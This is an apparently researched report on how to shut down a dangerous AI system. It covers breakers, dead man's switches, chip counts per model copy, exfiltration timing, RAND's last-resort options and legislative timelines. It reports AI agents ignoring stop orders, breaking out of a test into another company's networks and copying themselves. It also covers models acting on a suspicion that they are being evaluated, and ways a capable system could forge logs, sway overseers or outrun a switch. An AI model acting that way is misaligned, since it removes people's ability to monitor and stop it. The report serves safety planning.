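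Anthropic tested its own monitor by running 40 simulated attacks past it ten times each. The monitor never caught half of the attacks, and it caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the figures are more relevant to a system that is trying to avoid notice and do not predict how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehavior. Outside evaluators from METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

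Even accurate information about a system may not settle whether to shut it down. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control. Without an agreed threshold, a system may be able to delay a shutdown without hiding everything, by leaving the evidence unclear while experts argue.

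Independent monitoring costs money, produces false alarms and gives more people access to customers' private data. A company could reduce the privacy risk by measuring only power and data volumes, but those readings reveal the least about what a computation is for.

### The tools and suppliers behind the switch

Many modern breakers contain small computers that control when they open. Technicians adjust them with laptops, contractors service them, and the wiring diagrams are usually files on a company server. A breaker can therefore have no network connection and still depend on equipment that does. *Hardening against AI takeover* raises this objection to the RAND paper and cites Stuxnet, a malicious program that crossed an air gap (the physical separation between a machine and outside networks) and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Stuxnet came to light in 2010, so human attackers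 did this well before today's AI models existed.

AI adds a new form of the problem because a model could help build its own switch. An engineer might ask an AI assistant to draft the wiring diagram, write the breaker's software or prepare the test procedure, and that assistant might run on the model the breaker is meant to stop. Most such contributions would presumably be harmless, but nobody could rule out a flaw just by reading the assistant's explanation of its work.

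The owner can protect the switch with old-fashioned measures, such as choosing simple parts, buying them from more than one manufacturer, keeping the diagrams on paper, and having a second engineer trace the finished wiring by hand. People who had no part in the design should test the switch before sealing it. These measures make the equipment slower to build and repair, and few data-center suppliers now specialize in parts without electronics.

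Testing the switch reduces the need to trust every supplier. If a hall loses power every time the button is tested, any hidden defect must be one that appears only in a real emergency. Software can be written to behave properly only during tests, as Volkswagen's emissions software was. A coil and a spring work the same way in a test as in an emergency, which may be the best argument for using them.

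Regular tests also find ordinary faults. Suppose a breaker develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average. If staff test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the breaker is faulty at any given moment is about 0.5/20, or 2.5%. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.2%. A data center with two supplies to each rack can test one breaker at a time without stopping any work, but this does not answer the most important question, whether the servers stop when both breakers open. To find out, the operator has to shut down a working hall on purpose.

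A full drill also tests the staff. They learn which breakers to open, who may give the order and what to do if the telephone system is down. Staff who have shut down a hall before are also less likely to hesitate. The riders who walked past the marked button in the Massachusetts subway had probably never pressed one.

### Why the earlier measures might all fail together

The Brown white paper gives four ways the less drastic measures could fail, from an unwilling developer to people who cannot agree that control is lost. If these failures were independent and each had a 10% chance, all four would coincide once in 10,000 cases. Colgan and colleagues reject this calculation because a capable system could cause the failures itself. It could influence the people who would give the order, compromise the computers that would carry it out, or supply false monitoring data so that nobody concluded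 that anything was wrong.

A single deception might cause several of these failures. False logs give a developer a reason to keep a profitable service running and give officials something to disagree about. The chance that all the earlier measures fail may then be close to the chance that one deception works.

This argument is about what a capable adversary would do, and no known incident, including the July 2026 breakout, comes close to what it describes. Even in the white paper's hypothetical case, one of the failures comes from an ordinary commercial license, not from the agent. But the argument does imply that the last measure on the ladder should share as few people, networks and sources of information as possible with the measures above it. A utility that waits for the developer to confirm an emergency does not meet that standard.

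### What a dead man's switch changes

With an ordinary switch, a system runs until someone orders a stop, so confusion, delay and broken equipment can all keep it running. The same problems can stop a system on a dead man's switch, because it needs regular renewals to keep running. It must either obtain these from the people who give them or forge them.

At a data center, the device could be a simple timer that controls the current to the coil holding a breaker closed. A member of staff resets the timer by turning a key once every eight-hour shift. If nobody does, an alarm sounds, the timer runs out, and the breaker opens. The breaker has to be between the batteries and the racks so that the batteries can't keep the racks running after it opens. An AI system would need the signing keys discussed earlier to forge an electronic renewal, but it would need a person in the room to turn a metal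 key.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) asks for the same default in automatic circuit breakers for AI, so that a compromised breaker disconnects the system. Gruetzemacher would not generally use them to shut down a whole region's power or communications, because a false alarm would do too much harm.

The dead man's switch helps most with two of the failures that Colgan and colleagues describe. The system stops for lack of renewal if the developer is unable to act, or if the people who must agree to a renewal cannot agree. The switch helps much less against false information, since in the hacking case the firm would have kept renewing for weeks.

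A renewal is more useful when it depends on fresh evidence. Suppose someone checks independent records before each weekly renewal and has a 10% chance each time of noticing that the system is deceptive. A deceptive system then has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of going undetected for ten weeks, and about a 6% chance for half a year. If the checker reads the same falsified logs every week, the later checks add almost nothing.

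Renewals can also continue without anyone deciding to give them. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack at the controls. A pedal should have applied the brakes when he was incapacitated, but a public inquiry found that the weight of his legs had held it in place. The train derailed at high speed, killing him and six passengers. Data-center staff who have to turn a key 1,095 times a year may start doing it without thinking, or attach a device that does it for them.

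The main drawback is mistaken shutdowns. If staff accidentally miss one renewal in 10,000, a building with three renewals a day will shut down by mistake about once every nine years. That might be acceptable for one building, but a thousand such buildings would have around 110 mistaken shutdowns a year. A longer grace period would prevent most of them, but it would also give a dangerous system more time.

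### Do energy controls fail for different reasons?

Supporters of a power cut-off often present it as one layer among several. A breaker still works after a password leaks, and operators can still cancel a password if a generator keeps the machines running. If software, chip and energy controls fail for unrelated reasons, having all three is far safer than having only one.

Suppose each of the three layers fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that a common cause defeats all three at once in 5% of cases, and that they still fail independently in the other 95%. All three then fail together about 5.1% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), roughly fifty times as often, and nearly all of the risk comes from the common cause.

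Adding another layer of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth layer that also fails 10% of the time, and is vulnerable to the same common cause, lowers the total failure rate only from 5.1% to 5.0%. If the fourth layer is immune to the common cause, the rate falls to about 0.5%. A fairly unreliable switch can therefore be worth adding if it differs enough from the others.

The 5% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for AI controls, but some common causes of failure are likely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision-making. A company might keep its software controls and its breakers behind the same login system, or have the same AI model monitor both. Most often, the same few managers would look at the same logs before using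 any of the three.

Once someone has decided to act, energy controls mostly fail for different reasons than credential controls, because diesel fuel and wiring have little to do with passwords or signing keys. But the decision to act is mostly vulnerable to the same failures. A false report that keeps managers from revoking an agent's credentials will also keep them from cutting its power. For the cut-off to work as an independent layer, it needs its own decision-makers, with their own evidence and the authority to act without the developer's agreement. That would mean more wrongful stops, and some organization would have to pay people to watch for an emergency that may never come.

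### What "out of reach" can mean

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. They imagine an AI trying to read a secret message between two people. As the AI's assumed abilities grow, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and finally use a one-time pad, a code that no amount of computing can break if the key is random, secret and never reused. Gruetzemacher likewise writes that people do not have to outsmart such a system, and lists human-controlled physical shutdown of energy infrastructure among the defenses that rest on limits it cannot get around. For example, once someone opens a hand-operated breaker that has no motor to close it, no software can restore the current.

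*Hardening against AI takeover* replies that people with ordinary human intelligence have already defeated many of these safeguards. A perfect code does not help if someone can talk one of its users into revealing the key. By the same reasoning, a breaker gives no protection if nobody opens it, and a sufficiently capable system would not need to touch the breaker because it could persuade people not to open it.

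The reply is right about the weak point, but safeguards still have some use, because each additional person the system must deceive, or meter it must falsify, is another chance for it to be exposed. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that their defenses might deny, delay and expose an attack. A switch is best described as out of reach only for systems below a particular level of ability.

| What the system can do | What would put a switch out of its reach | What remains exposed |
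|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions | Any control outside the agent's own program | Slow or inattentive owners |
| Break into well-defended networks | A hand-operated breaker with no software and no network connection | Maintenance tools, suppliers and electronic monitoring |
| Deceive and persuade people as well | Separate decision-makers and instruments, with one person able to stop the system | A false picture that all of them accept |
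| Outthink its overseers in nearly everything | Nothing that depends on a human decision | The decision to use the switch |

Stopping a system at the first level takes little more than an alert owner. In early 2026, an AI agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, and ignored her repeated instructions to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that she had to stop it with the digital equivalent of pulling the plug.

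The strongest models have reached the second level, at least in tests. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an attack on its hardest simulated network, which had strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public would not get the same results. But it would be unwise to design a switch on the assumption that a dangerous system's safeguards still work.

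The persuasion experiments show that some third-level abilities are also appearing, but nobody has demonstrated a model combining them with long-term deception to disable its own oversight. A physical cut-off with separate staff and instruments is most valuable against systems in this range, provided that no copy is running elsewhere. At the fourth level, a dead man's switch would still stop a system whose overseers had died or lost contact, but not one that had convinced them to keep renewing its permission to run. People could rely on the switch only if they used it before the system became that capable.

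## What if copies of the system are running somewhere else?

Even a well-protected breaker cannot stop a copy of the system in another building. The hacking agent in the Brown white paper's case cannot quickly set up such a copy, but Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents "seem to be able to transfer rapidly to almost any device". The number of places where a model could run depends first on how much hardware it needs.

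### How much hardware does one copy need?

Developers train leading models on many thousands of chips, but a finished model can run on far fewer. The main limit is memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights to run the model at a useful speed. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them. Thirteen chips leave only 40 gigabytes for the work in progress, so an operator would probably use 16, which fit in two ordinary AI servers.

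Engineers can lower this minimum to seven chips by storing each parameter in half a byte, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four of them could hold the original file.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, assume that a 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. The table below uses that figure and the minimum of 13 chips per copy. It also assumes that one copy can run 50 agents at once, since chips can process many requests together. The real number varies widely with the model and the task.

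| Chips | Approximate power | Copies of the model | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 kilowatts | 1 | 50 |
| 312 | 0.3 megawatts | 24 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 770 | 38,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7,700 | 385,000 |

Thirteen chips draw about as much power as two home chargers for electric cars and could run in the back room of an office. On these assumptions, 312 chips could run as many agents as broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 and would fit in about ten racks. Running 100,000 agents would take 26,000 chips and 26 megawatts, which is much harder to hide.

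Cutting the power at large sites would therefore shrink a dangerous system even if some copies kept running. That would help a great deal against harms that depend on volume, such as attacking hundreds of organizations at once, and would make it much harder for the surviving copies to train a stronger successor. But it would do little against a single agent that already had the password to something important.

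### Official, public and unauthorized copies

A popular model runs in many data centers at once, so that users get quick answers and an outage at one site doesn't interrupt the service. If someone cuts the power at one site, ordinary traffic-management software sends users' requests to the others. As Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." A developer can still stop its own service fairly easily, because it knows where every official copy is and can withdraw them all.

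Without the developer's help, the authorities would need its list of sites and a separate cut-off at each one. If there are 12 sites and each cut-off has an independent 95% chance of working in time, the chance that all 12 stop is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The usual precautions against outages make this kind of service harder to stop from outside.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those copies or list them all. The smaller models can also run outside data centers. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

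Cutting the power to a misbehaving agent can still work when it runs on public weights, because other people's copies don't have its instructions, saved notes or credentials. But the agent is easier to restart, because the weights can be downloaded again and only those much smaller files need to survive.

Barnett and colleagues suggest restricting the release of models with high-risk abilities, which requires no new technology. They also mention models that would run only on particular hardware, but rate that idea at their lowest level of readiness. Restricting public weights would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face ended the July 2026 attack with help from a downloadable Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

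Unauthorized copies are harder to deal with because the developer may not know that they exist. A thief, a dishonest employee or an agent could make one. But an agent can also act on distant computers without moving its weights. In the July breakout, the agents reached Hugging Face's networks while their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines (Foundation for American Innovation, *On the Loose*, 2026), so somebody could have found those machines and unplugged them.

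*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models available up to mid-2025. It found conflicting evidence on whether AI systems could copy themselves, and rated the ability "speculative". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that several newer models copied themselves to other computers in tests.

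Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a system has escaped its operators but still depends on machines that people can identify. A power cut-off is most useful during this window, which may last a little longer because copying a large file takes time. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident that spreads beyond one data center probably won't stop at two or three.

Once copies have spread, investigators have to find the hardware they run on. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a system through its internet address, and slowing its spread by having cloud companies and financial services check that their customers are real people. If the system has reached only a few data centers, these measures may be enough. If it is running on large numbers of personal computers, they think finding every copy could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

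A shutdown can also appear to succeed and then fail weeks later. Gruetzemacher warns that a system might leave dormant copies on other devices, ready to start again when people restore power and network connections. The framework therefore separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes it. Restoring power and connections before neutralization would bring back the danger. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the system was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do so except after an enormous disaster.

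### RAND's three last resorts

If the copies have spread around the world and nobody can find them all, governments might consider measures that affect every computer in a region. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. The paper assumes a system that threatens people on a catastrophic scale and can keep running without human maintenance.

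| Option | How it would work | Expected reach | Collateral damage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions at high altitude damage electronics on the ground | Strong effects over roughly 100,000 square kilometers per explosion | Widespread loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |
| Worldwide internet shutdown | Governments disable routing or address lookup, or disconnect major junctions | At best, most internet traffic | Disruption of finance, public safety, industry and other essential services | Unlikely to work fully, and would not remove the system |
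| Specialized AI | Programs spread between computers and crowd out or delete the rogue system | Any computer the programs can enter | Less damage to infrastructure, but people could lose control of the programs | More promising than the others, but highly speculative |

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces a pulse that creates a voltage in wires and other metal on the ground. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse could create 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, which may be enough to destroy small components. But buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it to about a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse might therefore do more damage to power lines and household electronics than to the chips it was meant to destroy.

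Covering a large area with a strong pulse would also take many explosions. Vermeer estimates 50 to 100 for the contiguous United States and about 150 for a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers could mistake these for the start of a war and retaliate. Even if they did not, the pulses would damage the electricity and communications that people needed to fight any surviving copies. Vermeer notes that if the authorities can identify specific data centers to target, they would do better to cut the power to those data centers or to the region.

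There is no central switch for shutting down the internet, which sounds like a less extreme option. Its networks continually exchange information about which routes to use. To stop this exchange worldwide, a government would need to control nearly all of the large companies that carry traffic between networks, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

The system that translates website names into numerical addresses may be an easier target. Twelve organizations run its top-level servers, and nine of them are based in the US. If all these servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once copies of their data stored elsewhere expired. But names are mainly a convenience for people, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

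Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough but much harder. It has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that closing the 10 or 20 most important exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would keep part of the network running. None of these methods would delete any copies of the system. A copy that already had its 13 chips could keep running offline, while the people searching for it would have to coordinate without the internet.

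Vermeer's third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. One version, "digital vermin", would multiply on the computers that the rogue system uses and consume their processing power. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue system's copies and delete them. Its operators could give it whole data centers, a large advantage over a rogue system that had to take computing power where it could. But a hunter with strict limits might lose to a rogue system that has none, and removing those limits might make the hunter dangerous too.

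Vermeer suggests combining the options, but the order matters because a hunter program needs powered data centers and working networks. Cutting either too early would take away its advantage. Gruetzemacher would use hunter programs mainly after containment, to remove what remained of the system, because they cannot quickly deprive it of the infrastructure it needs.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a system that has spread worldwide, so prevention is essential. Vermeer also favors local, regional and national responses that partners have planned together over one drastic action by a single country. On that view, switches at individual data centers are still worth having, but they have to work while the system has few copies and their locations are known.

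### What officials found hard in a simulated attack

RAND has also explored how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) reports the results of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran with four groups over two months beginning in spring 2025. About 50 people took part, a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played senior members of the US National Security Council who had to advise the president.

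The exercise begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, causes disruption nationwide, and resembles attacks reported elsewhere. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. By then the agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories.

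The main difficulty was identifying the attacker. If China was responsible, participants saw the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Preparing for a conflict with China would make that cooperation very difficult, so wrongly blaming China could ruin the best response to a rogue AI.

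Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2026. OpenAI didn't confirm to Hugging Face that its models were responsible until about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware. The company running the agents was in the same country as the victim and told it what had happened. Identifying the source could take much longer if the operator was hostile or didn't know it was hosting a copy.

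Participants thought it made sense to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolate data centers that might be compromised, whoever was responsible. Isolation is a good candidate for an early response because officials can reverse it if they turn out to be wrong, although it still disrupts the data centers' customers.

The groups wanted to switch off only the most dangerous equipment, but they didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could stop them selectively. They also had no list of the infrastructure to disconnect first and no good estimate of the harm that disconnecting it would cause. Many of the robots might be foreign-made, so US officials would also need help from companies abroad. Some participants wanted physical switches built into such machines in case an attacker had taken over the software.

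One group pointed out that if agents had compromised the telephone and computer networks, officials could not trust the systems they would use to arrange the shutdown. Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. That judgment is little evidence of how likely such a spread is, because the exercise's designers made it part of the story. The confusion over attribution is more informative, since it arose in every run before anyone knew that AI was responsible.

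### Copies in other countries

Participants in all four runs wanted to set up a way to contact China about a rogue AI before a crisis. A US utility cannot disconnect a data center in another country, and a US cloud company can switch off only the machines it controls. If a copy is running on a foreign company's chips, somebody in that country has to act.

A foreign government might hesitate to cut off its own businesses based on evidence from another country, possibly a rival. It might also suspect a trick, or hope to study the system. Gruetzemacher writes that dealing with a system established in several countries would require governments either to coordinate or to violate other nations' sovereignty, and proposes that they agree in advance on how to carry out simultaneous shutdowns. Such an agreement would also need a way to share evidence quickly without revealing how each government obtained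 it.

### Keeping AI chips in registered data centers

Governments could make copies easier to find by limiting where large groups of AI chips may operate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would initially have continuous access to the chips in those facilities. Governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers to find chips kept elsewhere.

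The treaty is mainly meant to prevent the training of more capable models, and its limit is less useful against copies of finished ones. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for the trillion-parameter model described above, so one unregistered copy could run without exceeding the limit. Lowering the limit to 12 chips would exclude that model if it were stored at one byte per parameter, but a version stored at half a byte per parameter would still fit.

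For chips in registered data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because the operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point, which has to come after any backup power. They also think governments could track new chips, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and their essential parts.

Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of the plan. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research organization that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. But Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold the chips for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, using public sources, so a government with legal powers could probably find many more. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory,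 100,000 of them could run about 7,700 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but smaller ones may look like ordinary buildings. A site just below that size could hold more than 700 copies of the system. NERC's proposed US register of large computing sites would not list it either, because the register would only cover sites of 20 megawatts or more.

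Some steps would not need a treaty. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments require large computing companies to report where their AI data centers are. Universities and startups that own a few chips could receive tax breaks or other support for moving them into large data centers. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers on sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would have trouble getting in. Barnett and colleagues give centralization the middle of three grades for readiness and argue that international tracking should begin soon because delay will make it harder.

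The Chip Security Act, which covers only exported chips, would do much less. Newsroom America reports that the act would accept a company's own written statement, as well as inspections and location signals. Rehman (2026) objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so an owner who expected a visit could move the chips beforehand. A written statement would be even less reliable if the owner wanted to hide a copy of the system.

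Centralization would also take some control away from small owners, and a fault or an attack at one large site would affect more users. Centralization becomes less effective as dangerous models need less hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which a measure stops working, and they expect the search for hidden chips to reach it first. Their plan leaves out gaming cards and ordinary computers. Barnett and colleagues also hope to exempt consumer machines, but say this may not be possible if advanced models have already spread or if dangerous uses need very little computing power.

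## How early must the switch be built, and how fast must it act?

A shutdown works best early, while a dangerous system has few copies in known places. Building a switch takes months or years, so the equipment, the law and the trained staff may not exist when somebody needs them. Even if they do, the people in charge may have to use the switch within minutes, and the system may have moved before they notice the danger and agree on a response.

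### How long each part takes to build

Staff procedures and software are the quickest to change. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI traced that month's breach of Hugging Face to its own agents. By August 26 it had greatly expanded its monitoring of internal training and tests, but it was still building a tool to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

Congress is much slower. The Chip Security Act took 19 months from its introduction to get the last approval for inclusion in the annual defense bill. The June text would then allow another year to write the requirement, for a total of about 31 months. Perez mentions the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. On the same schedule, its first rules would arrive in February 2029.

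Authorities sometimes move faster than this. FERC gave NERC less than six months to submit its first standards for large computing sites, and the Texas law gave utilities about six months to arrange a way to disconnect new customers.

The table gives rough times for each part. Where the basis is an estimate, the figure could easily be wrong by half.

| Part of the switch | Time to build | Basis |
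|---|---|---|
| Alarms, on-call staff and a written procedure | One to three months | OpenAI's changes after the July breach |
| A full drill in a working hall | A few months | Estimate, since customers need notice |
| A license check in chip firmware | Three to six months to develop, up to a year to reach existing chips | Petrie |
| A cut-off between the batteries and the racks | Six to 18 months | Estimate, assuming that new switchgear can take a year to arrive |
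| A guard processor for existing chips | Up to two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| A federal law and its first rules | About two and a half years | The Chip Security Act |
| An off-switch inside new chips | Three years or more, then years of replacement | Estimate, given that no public prototype existed in April 2026 |

Delay is a particular problem for chips because the stock is growing so fast. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, each year of delay roughly triples the computing power that has no switch.

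The same growth would help once the switches became mandatory. Two years later, the older chips would supply only a tenth of the world's AI computing power, which would limit what anyone could train on them. The growth would do much less to limit copies of a finished model, because the old chips would still exist and a single copy needs very few of them.

### Setting the work against the forecasts

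These times are short enough only if the work is finished before a system can obstruct it, and forecasters disagree about how long that leaves. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. His median estimate for full automation is 2040, though he gives about a 20% chance that a rapid acceleration will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

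If Congress has to act first and takes 31 months from January 2027, and data centers then need a year to install the equipment, the switches would be ready in August 2030. That is probably too late on Patel's view. It would be about ten years early on Erdil's median, but Erdil's figures still imply at least a one-in-five chance of being late. If owners started now instead of waiting for a law, many sites could have a cut-off by mid-2028.

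A breaker, a procedure and a drill make sense under both Erdil's and Patel's forecasts, but the case for building an off-switch into new chips depends on which forecast is right. Such switches might not cover most of the world's computing power until the early 2030s, so they are a sensible investment on Erdil's median and a doubtful one on Patel's.

Neither forecast covers when a system could obstruct a switch, which might come earlier. Delaying a purchase order or weakening a design takes less ability than defeating a finished breaker. The forecasts are also unstable. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. His estimate has since changed by years, in less time than Congress takes to pass a bill.

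In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that two later models exceeded that trend. Over the 31 months that a law might take, task length would grow about 15-fold if it doubled every eight months and nearly 100-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Trends like these often change, so the figures are only a rough guide to how different AI systems might be by the time a law took effect.

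### Why people wait

A company that installs a switch pays for it now, while the emergency it is meant for may never come. Its competitors may decide not to install one. Officials face a similar choice, and Barnett and colleagues suspect that governments may not be concerned enough to act until an emergency happens.

One common idea is to watch an AI system for dangerous abilities and switch it off if they appear. Conitzer points out that by the time people recognize such abilities, the system may already be able to prevent its own shutdown. Similarly, if officials wait to build the switch until they have proof that a system could resist shutdown, they will start when it can already resist.

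Waiting would be more reasonable if the warnings were reliable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that weak systems that misbehave are likely to do it clumsily, which alerts people while the harm is still small. But a more capable system can better predict which misbehavior people will notice and correct, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows.

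A system could only hold back in this way if it had some idea of when people were testing it, and current models often do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the same figure.

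A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that suspicion. If it suspects a test everywhere, including in ordinary use, the suspicion can't help it tell tests from ordinary use. The 96% figure covers only tests, so it doesn't show how often the model suspects a test during real work.

Other evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes affects what it does. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts. The figures for three recent Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

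Models may also become less likely to say when they recognize a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned it in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a system that can deceive people and recognize tests could appear harmless during testing and then act differently in use.

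None of this shows that a current model is hiding dangerous goals. But it does make a clean test result a weak reason to postpone building a switch, and a weaker one as models get better at spotting tests. A construction program that starts on a fixed date doesn't depend on test results, though it may spend money on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary.

### A plan for acting late

Barnett and colleagues have a plan, called "Last-minute Wake-up", for a world in which government leaders take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already done serious harm.

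In the plan's emergency stage, the authorities would find and shut off the machines running a dangerous system, and try to keep the system from spreading. They would also want circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread to the rest. In the longer stage that follows, governments would monitor AI chips worldwide and strictly limit the computing power that anyone could use for training. They would ban research into more efficient training methods, which would let people do more with the same chips. They might also have to monitor or restrict existing models.

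Despite its name, the plan depends heavily on early work. Monitors can distinguish dangerous computations from harmless ones only if someone has already developed the technology to do so. Without it, governments might have to shut the chips off completely instead of letting some verified work continue. Much of the benefit of preparing early is therefore the ability to shut down selectively.

Some of the preparation needs no new technology. Barnett and colleagues give their highest readiness grade to tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers. They argue that governments should build the rest before they need it, because controlling dangerous AI after its release "will require much more invasive measures, and may not be possible at all".

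The argument is persuasive for records and inspections, which are cheap and remain useful as the technology changes. The case for specialized hardware is less clear, because equipment designed in 2027 might suit that year's chips and models but fit later ones badly. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, which some people would regard as a danger in itself.

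### The time available in an emergency

Once the switch exists, it still has to act in time. Somebody has to detect the problem, decide to stop the system and carry out the decision. The switch works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time the system needs to get beyond the switch.

The last of these depends on what the system is doing. If it is copying itself to machines elsewhere, much of the time goes into sending the weights. The trillion-parameter model described earlier takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the time to send it.

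| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send one terabyte | A response that could be fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | An automatic cut-off |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | An automatic cut-off, or staff already at their desks |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | On-call staff |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | Managers who meet the same day |
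| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | An investigation lasting a week |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | An investigation lasting two months |

Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve these times. The system would also have to find enough chips at the other end, load the file and start running, but a careful planner would not count on those steps to cause any delay.

The time available to stop a copy runs from the start of the transfer, which may be well before the first alert. If an alarm sounds ten minutes into a transfer at 10 gigabits per second, about three minutes remain. A technician could use up that time just walking to the breaker. Withdrawing a model can take longer than that even when the developer cooperates. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 after a government demand in June 2026.

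### What limits on outgoing data buy

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows a transfer and gives people more time to decide whether to use the switch. A transfer that takes 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second takes nine days at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic announced controls of this general kind in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025).

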